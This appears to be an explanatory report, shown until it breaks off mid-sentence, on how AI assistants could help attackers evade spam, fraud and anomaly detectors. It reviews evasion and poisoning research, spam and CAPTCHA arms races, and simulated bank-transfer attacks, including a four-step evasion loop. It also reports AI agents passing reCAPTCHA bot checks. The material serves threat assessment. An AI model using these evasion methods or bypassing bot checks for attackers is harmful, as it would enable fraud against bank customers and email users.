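# How general-purpose AI models could help attackers adapt to fraud, spam and anomaly detectors

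## What does a fraud or spam detector do, and what is an adaptive attack on it?

A fraud or spam detector is a program that scores how suspicious each incoming event (a message, a payment, a new account) looks, and triggers a block, a delay or a human review when the score is too high. Email providers run detectors on incoming mail, banks run them on payments, and online platforms run them on sign-ups and posts. Detectors are necessary because of the volume of events, with the European Central Bank (2026) counting 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025. Much fraud still gets through, and the European Banking Authority (2025) put it at €4.2 billion in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023.

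Fraudsters and spammers change tactics when a detector blocks them. A spammer whose mail stops arriving rewords it, and a thief whose payment the bank declines tries a smaller amount. Someone who adjusts to a particular defence and what it blocks is an *adaptive attacker*. The speed of adaptation used to depend on the attacker's time and skill. General-purpose AI models can now write, explain and program on request, so they could plausibly shorten the work. How much they help depends on which parts of the work were slow, and that depends on how detectors operate.

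### From an email or a payment to a score

A simple spam filter turns an email into *features*, which are measurable properties of the message. It might have one feature per word, worth 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Each feature has a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words that appear. Suppose "loan" has a weight of 1.5, "guaranteed" 2.0, "click" 1.0 and every other word 0 (invented numbers). An email advertising a loan that contains all three words scores 4.5. If the threshold is 3.0, the filter sends it to the spam folder. This design is called a linear classifier, and Lowd and Meek (2005) concentrated on it in *Adversarial Learning*, partly because many spam filters had that form. Current filters use much more than single words, but they still compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

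*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five stages of checking a card payment. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance, whether the card is active and similar details, all within milliseconds. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look clearly wrong. The chapter's example rule denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. The bank authorises payments that pass both stages. The system adds *aggregated features* only after authorisation. These compare the purchase with the cardholder's history, such as their average spending or the location of earlier purchases. Scoring rules and a statistical model then use the full set of features to compute a fraud score. The most suspicious payments become alerts for human investigators, who call the cardholder and block the card if the payment was fraudulent.

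Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, modelled the system that an industrial partner ran every day. In their account, investigators' verdicts go back to the model as labelled examples, and the model usually retrains once, at the end of the day. Customers dispute some other payments, often much later. The remaining payments, including any fraud that nobody noticed, count as genuine after enough time (perhaps a month) without a complaint.

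Banks combine different scoring methods. Hand-written rules are easy to read, but they catch only schemes that somebody has already spotted. One of the handbook's examples gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made within an hour of another one on a different continent. A supervised classifier learns its own weights from labelled past events, and can combine many weak signals that no investigator would think to put together. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this by far the most popular approach in card fraud detection. An anomaly detector needs no labels. It models what is normal for a customer or a computer and flags departures from it, so in principle it can catch a new kind of attack. But honest people often do unusual things, and Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that methods without labels struggle to cover every legitimate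 pattern.

A classifier can also learn something very like a hand-written rule. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* chapter describes a small decision tree trained on real card payments. The main fraud pattern in the tree was a terminal with recent frauds combined with a customer who had made 14 or more purchases in the previous 24 hours. Thieves buy quickly because they want to use a stolen card as often as they can while it works. A thief who learned of this rule could avoid it by spacing out purchases, but would then make fewer purchases per card.

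### Why a defender cannot simply lower the threshold

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments (the *false positive rate*).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate payments | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

Of 5,795 alerts, 800 are right. In the notation of probability:

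$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.005} \approx 0.14$$

About six in seven alerts concern an honest customer. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest payments produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

The bank could catch more of the remaining 200 frauds by lowering the threshold. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 90% and the false positive rate to 2%. These figures are also invented, but lowering a threshold never reduces either rate. The bank now catches 900 frauds and raises 19,980 false alerts, so fewer than 5% of its alerts are for actual fraud. Each additional fraud caught comes with about 150 additional false alerts. Some of these block an honest customer's card, and the others call for phone calls that investigators have no time to make. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues,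 in agreement with their industrial partner, assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

One fraud in a thousand lies between the rates found in two sets of real payments. About 0.2% of the roughly 75 million online card payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied were fraudulent, and at that rate a larger share of the detector's alerts would be correct. The rate across all non-cash payments is far lower. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* gives around nine million fraud incidents in the euro area for the second half of 2025, which is roughly 0.01% of the 83.5 billion payments the ECB reports. At that rate, fewer than two in a hundred alerts from the detector in the table would be correct.

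The same arithmetic applies outside banking. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He assumed that 2 log records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, because people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

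An attacker benefits from making a fraudulent payment look like most ordinary ones, because the bank then cannot catch it by moving the threshold without also blocking payments from many of its own customers.

### Evasion as a problem of cost

*Evasion* means changing a malicious event so that the detector passes it while it still serves the attacker's purpose. Write $x$ for the original event, $x'$ for the changed version, $s(x')$ for its score, $t$ for the threshold and $c(x, x')$ for the cost of the change. The attacker then wants to solve:

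$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < t \ \text{ and } \ x' \in P$$

where $P$ is the set of events that still achieve the purpose.

The loan advert scored 4.5 against a threshold of 3.0. Removing "loan" ruins the advert and lowers the score only to 3.0, which is not below the threshold. Removing "guaranteed" lowers the score enough but weakens the pitch. Suppose "meeting" and "attached" have weights of −0.9 and −0.8 because they mostly appear in honest office mail. Adding both to the original advert lowers its score to 2.8 and leaves the pitch intact. A spammer who minds two stray words less than a weaker pitch would choose this version.

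Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, call the cheapest way to evade a detector the minimum cost camouflage. The attacker uses it only if it costs less than getting through is worth. A spammer, for example, will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A detector that attackers can always evade in principle may therefore still be worth running, if even the cheapest evasion would leave them without a profit.

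Alternatively, the attacker can set a limit on changes to an event and look for the lowest score within that limit. Biggio, Corona and colleagues prefer this version in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), because an event that only just slips under the threshold is caught once the defender lowers the threshold slightly. That is true where few honest events score near the threshold. Where many do, lowering it even slightly causes a large number of false alarms, because honest events far outnumber malicious ones. Both versions remain in use, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls this one a fixed-budget attack and the other a minimum-norm attack.

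Criminals seldom solve either problem explicitly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation, so the formula describes their goal but not their method.

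### What the attacker knows, observes and can change

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the detector's internal workings, including its weights, and can directly work out the smallest change needed to evade it, as with the loan advert. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the detector's decisions. Real attackers often have something in between, called *grey-box* access in the literature. For example, a fraudster may have a fair idea which features banks use but not know the weights.

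Black-box attackers learn about a detector through *probes*, which are attempts made to find out how it responds. *Feedback* is anything they can observe about its decision, such as a declined payment or a test message that lands in the spam folder. Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer who can submit test messages to a simple linear filter can find a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if each word added or removed counts as one change. They also proved that the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. In practice, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

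Sending a thousand test payments is much harder than sending a thousand test emails, because each payment needs a working stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force attack in which a fraudster compromises a batch of cards, runs payments on them and notes which go through. Cards cost money, and automatic checks limit how fast anyone can use them. The feedback is also late and ambiguous, because a payment that goes through today may still lead an investigator to block the card tomorrow. And because the bank scores each card against that card's own history, a pattern that worked on one card may fail on the next. Most of these difficulties would go away with unlimited cards, so the open question, according to Lunghi and colleagues, is how many cards make the threat realistic.

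Attackers also face *feasibility constraints*, which are limits on which features they can change and by how much. A spammer can alter nearly every word. A thief can choose the amount and time of a payment but cannot change what the cardholder bought last month, and usually cannot know the recent number of frauds at a given terminal, which some detectors use as a feature. In the formula, these constraints shrink the set of versions the attacker can choose from. Lunghi and colleagues think that the payments an attacker would need are often extremely hard to find and sometimes don't exist. Most of the early successes came from image recognition, where an attacker faces few such limits, so results from that field should be treated with caution here.

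Evasion leaves the detector unchanged, whereas *poisoning* feeds it misleading examples so that it learns the wrong pattern. Axelsson mentions that an intruder can do this to an anomaly detector by gradually training it to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning very difficult against a large card network, because even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough payments to matter. However, they add that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, which would make poisoning easier.

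Banks retrain their detectors because of *concept drift*, a change in the data over time that makes what a detector learned less accurate. For example, cardholders spend differently during the holidays, and fraudsters come up with new schemes. Drift can also hinder attackers, because the bank has replaced the model they probed last month. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for handling drift allow for data that change over time, but not for data that change because of the classifier. Adaptive attackers routinely change their fraud in response to the detector, so a better detector causes the next change.

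### Four degrees of help from an assistant

Here, an *assistant* is a general-purpose AI model that someone uses in conversation or as an agent that runs tools. Its *uplift* is how much more speed, scale or success an attacker has with it than without it. An assistant can help with the attacker's problem to four degrees.

- It can explain how detectors work: which features a bank probably uses, or why a message might look like spam. This moves a novice from black-box towards grey-box knowledge. Much of the material is in textbooks already, so the gain is largely time.
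- It can rewrite content. The attacker supplies a message and gets back versions that keep its purpose in different words. Candidates for $x'$ become very cheap, at least for text. A card's spending history stays as it was.
- It can build testing tools, such as software that trains a stand-in for the real detector and scores candidates against it, or that keeps track of which probes passed. A person still reads the results and decides what to try next.
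- It can run a *closed loop*, in which software tests an attack, reads the result and revises the attack without a person at each step. The search for $x'$ is then fully automatic. What still slows it down lies outside the software, mainly the price of a probe and the wait for feedback.

The evidence in later sections falls under different degrees of these. A model that writes a fluent scam message has demonstrated rewriting, but not the ability to find out which version got past the filter and use that to write the next one.

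## What did the arms races over spam and CAPTCHAs show?

Spammers have been adapting to filters since the 1990s, and researchers have kept millions of their messages. Nearly all of these messages predate capable AI assistants, so they provide a baseline for how fast attackers adapted on their own and what resources they needed. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, are a useful second case because software was eventually able to solve them.

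### From keyword lists to Bayesian filters

Early filters looked for words such as "free" or senders on a blocklist. Spammers easily got round both by misspelling the words and changing addresses. When most blocklists updated hourly, some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then moved to the next. Others rented home computers that specialists had infected with malware. At least one supplier charged $3 per machine per month.

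A Bayesian filter learns its word list from examples. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in honest mail, uses the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word is spam, and combines the probabilities of all the words. The programmer Paul Graham popularised the method in 2002. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam, and that misspellings made spam easier to catch. In his mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998, because honest correspondents sometimes write "Viagra" but hardly ever "V1agra". The gap would be smaller for most people, as Graham received a lot of honest mail about spam. A misspelling helps only the first spammers to use it, because the filter then learns it from their messages.

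Other tricks exploited the difference between what a person sees and what a program reads. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) listed eleven that he had met while writing the free filter POPFile. Some spammers put an invisible comment in the middle of a word, or wrote innocent words in white on a white background. Another trick cut the text into vertical strips placed side by side in a table, so that the reader saw sentences and the filter read fragments of words. He usually made POPFile reconstruct what the reader would see, but he had no good answer yet to messages that a script assembled on opening. Graham's filter could score these without reconstructing them, because scripts were so rare in legitimate mail that the presence of one raised a message's spam score.

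Spammers' tricks lasted longer when they had more variants. Spammers wrote letters as numeric codes in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003, but this trick had disappeared by 2004, after filters began checking for it. Words can be split with comments or other tags in many ways, and the share of spam using that trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

Graham thought rewriting spam in less spammy language was the only strategy likely to beat his filter. This was hard because a mortgage advert had to avoid not only "mortgage" (0.9995) and "lenders" (0.9862), but also every euphemism that earlier mortgage spammers had used up. Programmers could sell spammers software that inserted random words, but the software couldn't rewrite a sales pitch. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. The work therefore fell to individual spammers, whom he considered much less capable than the people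 who wrote their software. An AI assistant can do this rewriting for them, but it doesn't remove Graham's other reason for optimism, which was that he expected toned-down spam to sell less.

### Finding the words that get a message through

The loan advert in the previous section got past its filter with two innocent words, but a real spammer first has to find out which words the filter treats as innocent. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes an experiment he had presented in 2004, in which he tried to get spam past the filter POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He then included a hidden image that notified the sender when a message had arrived, and used a second Bayesian filter to learn from the successes which of the added words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small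 set of words that could get a spam past POPFile.

The words were specific to one inbox. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Ten thousand messages is an absurd number to send to reach one reader, who could stop the attack by turning off remote images.

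A large email provider that trains one filter for all its users is a better target, because words that get spam through once may work on millions of accounts. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested this kind of attack on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the word weights together to fit the labels. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages the attacker needed to find those words.

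| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without feedback, the attacker picked words that were common in news stories or everyday English but rare in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since so many spammers were already using them. With feedback, the attacker started from a message that the filter only just blocked, added candidate words and noted which ones got it through. A filter's performance on ordinary mail did not predict how well it would resist this kind of probing. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but it was much easier to beat with feedback because it gave some words such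 large weights that a handful of them could outweigh a whole sales pitch.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek gave the attacker a harder task: disguising one particular message with close to the fewest possible changes. The attacker needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of candidate words. More than half the time, the disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum. In the worst case it took 50% more, well below the limit of twice the minimum that Lowd and Meek had proved.

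Whether it is practical to send that many test messages depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for finding a word list that gets 10 million emails delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining the filters as a defence. The feedback attacks first cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, and often slightly more. But the test didn't let the simulated spammer adapt to the retrained filters. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They also considered having the filter look for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea on the grounds,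 fairly speculative in 2005, that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into plausible sentences.

### Classification as a game

Retraining responds to an attack after it has happened. Dalvi and colleagues tried to compute the response in advance, by treating filtering as a game in which each side has costs and rewards. In their simplest version the spammer earns 20 points for a delivered spam and pays 1 point for each added word, so will add up to 20 words. The defender works out which disguise this spammer would choose for each possible spam, and then asks how likely an incoming message $x'$ is to be one of those disguises:

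$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the version the spammer would send in place of $x$. It equals $x$ when disguising the message is unnecessary or not worthwhile. A message full of unusually innocent words now looks suspicious if many spam messages would become identical to it once disguised.

They tested the idea on mail to a linguistics discussion list that included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them when they were unaltered and all 481 after the spammer added words. A filter that anticipated the spammer's changes missed only 93 of the messages with added words. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164. Against the anticipating filter, replacing words with synonyms therefore worked better than adding words.

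These results assume a spammer who knows the filter completely, plays perfectly and never notices that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions unrealistic, and the results depend heavily on the last one. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. When the spammer could only add words, the game never settled. Words that spammers used became suspicious, so spammers dropped them. After a while the words looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. Real spam later went through similar cycles.

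### Poisoning the training mail

Attackers can also exploit retraining, because spammers write some of the mail that the filter learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker aims to make the filter so annoying that the victim switches it off, and sends emails containing about 90,000 words common in online discussions. When the victim correctly labels these emails as spam, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails added to 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

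The attack emails are conspicuous even at 1% of the training mail because they are so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set. Nelson and colleagues tested a defense that measured each email's effect on the filter's accuracy before training on it, and it caught every dictionary email without flagging ordinary spam. The defense failed against a more targeted attack, in which a sender guesses the words of one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, and trains the filter to block it. When attackers sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targeted emails.

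Graham-Cumming's own poisoning attack flooded a filter with spams that each contained one nonsense word, to get real spam delivered. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams through.

Spammers seem to have had little interest in these attacks. Justin Mason had co-written a 2004 report on a very similar one, and in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) said he hadn't seen spammers using it. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it might be right, because a spammer who ruins a filter helps every other spammer as much as himself, and so has less reason to do that than to get his own messages past it.

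### How quickly spammers reacted to new rules

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, examines what spammers did in practice, whereas the experiments show what a spammer could do. The researchers took 2.2 million messages collected between 1998 and 2010 by spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. They ran each message through six releases, dated 2002 to 2009, of SpamAssassin, a free filter built largely from hand-written rules. SpamAssassin's rules are public, so a spammer could read them and test messages on a private copy without an email provider seeing the tests.

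The new rules in each release matched fewer and fewer messages after the release date, except in the newest release, which had been out for less than a year. Most releases performed best on spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any of the other five on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on under 30% of the spam from 2007. Within months, spammers had abandoned much of what it detected. The yearly figures can't show the timing more precisely. They also don't show whether the new tactics worked, because the traps record what spammers sent, not what reached an inbox.

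Some spam traits nearly disappeared after SpamAssassin began detecting them, while others became more common. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and badly forged message identifiers fell from 23% to 1%. Both were easy to fix. Of the ten examples Guerra and colleagues list of traits that became more common, five concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. The person writing the advert may have had no control over that, or may not have known that it mattered.

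Many spammers didn't adapt at all. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for only 60% of spam, and the rest looked more like spam from earlier years. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders used old bulk-mail software or still believed in old tricks. About 41% of all messages were of a kind that even older releases mostly caught. An AI assistant that brought the slowest spammers up to date could therefore change the average message a good deal without inventing any new tricks.

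Text in images followed the same course on a larger scale. Text filters couldn't read the words in a picture of an advert, and image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006, according to *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*. Defenders began recognising repeated images by a digital fingerprint. Spammers responded by adding blocks of random pixels that changed the fingerprint of every copy, and then by using animation from August 2006, according to Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). They also tried lettering that software couldn't read, but seem to have given it up because people couldn't read it either. Filter makers then began matching images that looked alike, and by Securelist's count image spam fell from 33% of spam in January 2007 to 18.8% in June. Image spam returned years later, and IBM reported new waves in December 2013. Defenders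 who delete old rules to make room for new ones are more exposed when an old tactic returns.

### Reputation and large learned systems

Because spammers could change content so easily, providers gave more weight to who sent a message and how that sender had behaved before. A new sender has no good reputation, and building one takes time. Sender authentication, which lets a provider check that mail comes from the domain it names, made it harder for spammers to exploit another sender's reputation.

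Large providers also had far more feedback than any spammer. By 2007 Hotmail was asking over 100,000 volunteers a day to label one message each. A spammer with a few test accounts learns whether a handful of messages arrived, while the provider gets reports from many recipients of the same campaign. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* describes machine learning driven by user feedback as the basis of Gmail's filtering.

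Later spam filters stopped some of the oldest tricks from working. Gmail adopted a component that represents words by how they look, so it treats "V1agra" as similar to "Viagra" without a rule for it. Google says the change improved its spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware blocks 20% more spam than before, and that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Users report only the scams they recognise, so reports would also fall if scams became more convincing.

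### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a task that is easy for people and hard for software. At first, the task was usually to type out distorted letters. Websites use CAPTCHAs on sign-up forms to stop spammers from creating thousands of accounts.

Attackers' first reliable way past CAPTCHAs was to pay people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that pass each puzzle to a low-paid worker and return the answer within seconds. Prices had fallen to around $1 per thousand puzzles. The researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the cost of solving it with the value of what it protects. At that price, it stops only attackers who would make less than about a tenth of a cent per solved puzzle.

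Software solvers attacked the puzzle itself, and websites couldn't stop them by distorting the letters further. In one set of tests, people's accuracy fell faster than the computer's as the distortion increased. As with a bank's threshold, extra strictness mostly hurt honest users. In 2014 Google announced that its software could read the hardest distorted text in its reCAPTCHA service with 99.8% accuracy. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023), which tested 1,400 people, participants got distorted text right 50% to 84% of the time and took 9 to 15 seconds, while published solvers were close to perfect in under a second.

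The 2014 version of Google's reCAPTCHA already judged visitors partly by their behaviour, showing many of them only a checkbox and keeping picture puzzles for doubtful cases. A version from 2018 sets no puzzle and gives the website a score between 0 and 1. This made the CAPTCHA much like a bank's fraud detector, with a threshold and false positives. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of the picture puzzles with an image-recognition model, and found evidence that the system's decisions depended heavily on cookies and browsing history.

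General-purpose agents can now do some of the same work as those purpose-built solvers, simply because they can use a browser. In July 2025 users saw OpenAI's ChatGPT agent tick a box to confirm that it was not a robot, then continue its task. Later that year the company Roundtable tested three models on reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The models had the most trouble with puzzles whose images changed or ran across several squares. The models of 2026 are considerably stronger, so these rates probably understate what an agent can do today. Agents save criminals only a little money, because human solvers were already so cheap. They make more difference to defenders, who can no longer assume that an automated visitor is unwelcome, since honest customers now use agents too.

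### What kept its value

The signals that failed fastest were those an attacker could change for free without making the message less effective, such as spelling, hidden text or the exact pixels of an image. Links held up better. About 95% of the spam Graham received in 2003 contained one, and he advised filter writers to concentrate on them because a spammer has to give the reader some way to respond. Changing a link means registering another domain or finding another host, which costs little, but more than changing a word. Sender reputation and browsing history also take time or money to fake, though a rented home computer already has some reputation and history.

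Restricting the feedback attackers received also helped. Graham-Cumming's random words worked only once he could see which messages arrived, and Lowd and Meek's attacker needed 2 to 15 times as many words without feedback as with it. But a provider that gives free accounts to anyone cannot stop spammers from mailing themselves to see which messages get through.

Spam rose from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, but most people saw little of it. Organisers of a public series of filter evaluations in those years found that filters did about as well on new mail as on old, so spam had not become harder to filter in any lasting way. They also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. At Hotmail, spammers adapted within a week to newly deployed techniques that had performed well on years of archived spam. ITPro's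 *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* later reported the company's claim that it caught spam and phishing with over 99.9% accuracy, at a time when 50–70% of Gmail's incoming messages were spam. Google was describing its own product, but the figure fits other evidence that large email providers kept up. They did so by constantly retraining on labels from very many users, which a small organisation running its own filter doesn't have. Websites that relied on CAPTCHAs did worse, because once software could solve a CAPTCHA, retraining could not turn it back into a task that only people can do.

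## How well do adaptive attacks work against fraud and money-laundering detectors?

In simulations, adaptive attacks on fraud detectors usually work well, and some never trigger an alert. Almost all the evidence comes from these simulations, in which researchers train a detector on a set of payments and attack it themselves. Researchers could watch real spammers adapt by collecting spam from inboxes, but banks rarely share their records of fraudulent payments. The simulations differ enormously in what the attacker knows and can change, which explains much of the difference in their results.

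### Why payments are harder to disguise than images

An attacker on an image classifier can alter any pixel, see the new label at once and try again. A thief with a stolen card can change the features that the bank computes only by making payments. Suppose a payment would pass if the card's average purchase over the past week were €40 and the card had made two purchases since yesterday. The thief has to find a real payment, or a series of them, that produces those numbers when combined with the cardholder's earlier purchases. Lunghi and colleagues point out that standard attacks work on the computed features, so they don't solve the problem of finding such payments.

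One payment also changes many features at once. The largest experiment below started from 174 features, while the attacker chose only the amount, time and number of transfers. Each transfer changes sums, averages and counts over periods from an hour to a month, so an attacker who makes one feature look normal may make another look suspicious.

Frauds are also very rare, and most attack methods are much less effective on such imbalanced data unless someone adapts them. This rarity makes experiments noisy, since a test set of several thousand payments may contain only ten frauds. Labels also arrive late, which makes it harder for the bank to train its detector and for the attacker to probe it.

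Finally, there is very little public data. Three of the studies below use the same 284,807 card payments, which Europeans made over two days in September 2013. Of these payments, 492 were fraudulent. To protect the cardholders, the publishers of the data replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical mixtures of the originals. Researchers can therefore measure whether a change to feature "V14" fools a detector, but not whether a thief could make that change. Research on money laundering has a similar problem. According to *Simulating and classifying behavior in adversarial environments based on action-state traces* (2020), most machine-learning papers in that field use their own simulators and data, and don't compare their results with other work.

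### Simulated thefts from an Italian bank's customers

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have had rare access to records of real bank transfers. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that makes frauds resemble the victim's usual transfers, and confirmed on data from one of Italy's largest banks that the attack was feasible. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues gave the attacker a separate detector that imitates the bank's. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds got through, depending on which detector the bank used. Knowing more about the bank's detector made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about it.

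Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, stretched the attack over two months and let the bank retrain along the way. Their attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers with malware, and so can see their past transfers and send new ones. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Draft a transfer whose amount and time fit the victim's habits.
2. Score it with the stand-in. If it looks suspicious, lower the amount and try again, or give up once the amount is too small to be worth stealing.
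3. Send the transfer. If the bank flags it, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses this victim.
4. If the transfer passes, wait until the bank has retrained with the fraud among its legitimate transfers, then come back for a larger amount.

Paladini and colleagues tested this against six detectors, using about 476,000 transfers by 58,508 customers from 2014 and 2015. Most of the frauds in the data were artificial because the bank's records contained few real ones. The grey-box attacker knew the bank's features and retraining schedule, while the black-box attacker knew neither. Both trained a stand-in for the detector on transfers from 2012 and 2013. The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector. The table gives the total stolen from the 30 victims with the greediest of three strategies, averaged over three runs.

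| Bank's detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | €62,549 | €60,338 | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €105,473 | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €371,697 | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €190,480 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €310,000 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €304,903 | €1,029,231 |

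Logistic regression and the support vector machine are linear classifiers here, like the spam filter in the first section. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The white-box attacker never triggered an alert. Across all three strategies, the black-box and grey-box attackers lost between 53% and 91% of their victims when the bank flagged a transfer, but they stole enough from the rest to make the attack profitable. Their stand-in for the bank's detector rejected about nine in ten of the transfers they drafted. The bank never saw these rejected drafts, which used only computing time. Of the transfers they sent, 49% to 83% got past the bank.

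The test was hard on the attacker in one respect, because the six detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, compared with 0.5% in the first section's example. A bank that could not handle so many false alerts would have to raise its threshold, and more frauds would pass. But the test also favoured the attacker, because even the black-box attacker had a large set of transfers from the target bank. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the attacker's data come from somewhere else.

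The paper describes the attack as poisoning, because the bank learns from frauds it has missed. The total stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week in the black-box and grey-box runs. But the missed frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of the bank's transfers, and retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no consistent difference. Much of the growth could have come from the attacker's strategy of asking for more each time, and from each successful fraud entering the victim's spending history, against which the bank judged the next one. Without a comparison run in which the bank never retrained, it is hard to tell how much the poisoning contributed. The evidence that such an attacker can steal steadily for weeks is much stronger, although retraining on simulated attacks cut the losses sharply for most of the detectors.

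### Learning from declined payments

Infecting a customer's device is much harder than buying a stolen card number. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues therefore designed the attack in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) for a thief who has stolen cards but no payment data and cannot see the cardholders' history. The thief learns by seeing which payments go through.

They divide the features of a payment into three groups: those the thief controls ($x_c$, such as the amount), those the thief can see but not change ($x_k$, such as the type of card), and those the thief cannot see ($x_u$, such as the cardholder's past purchases). Let $f$ be 1 if the detector blocks the payment and 0 if it lets it through. The thief wants a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing $x_c$ after seeing $x_k$, that gets as many payments as possible through in $T$ attempts:

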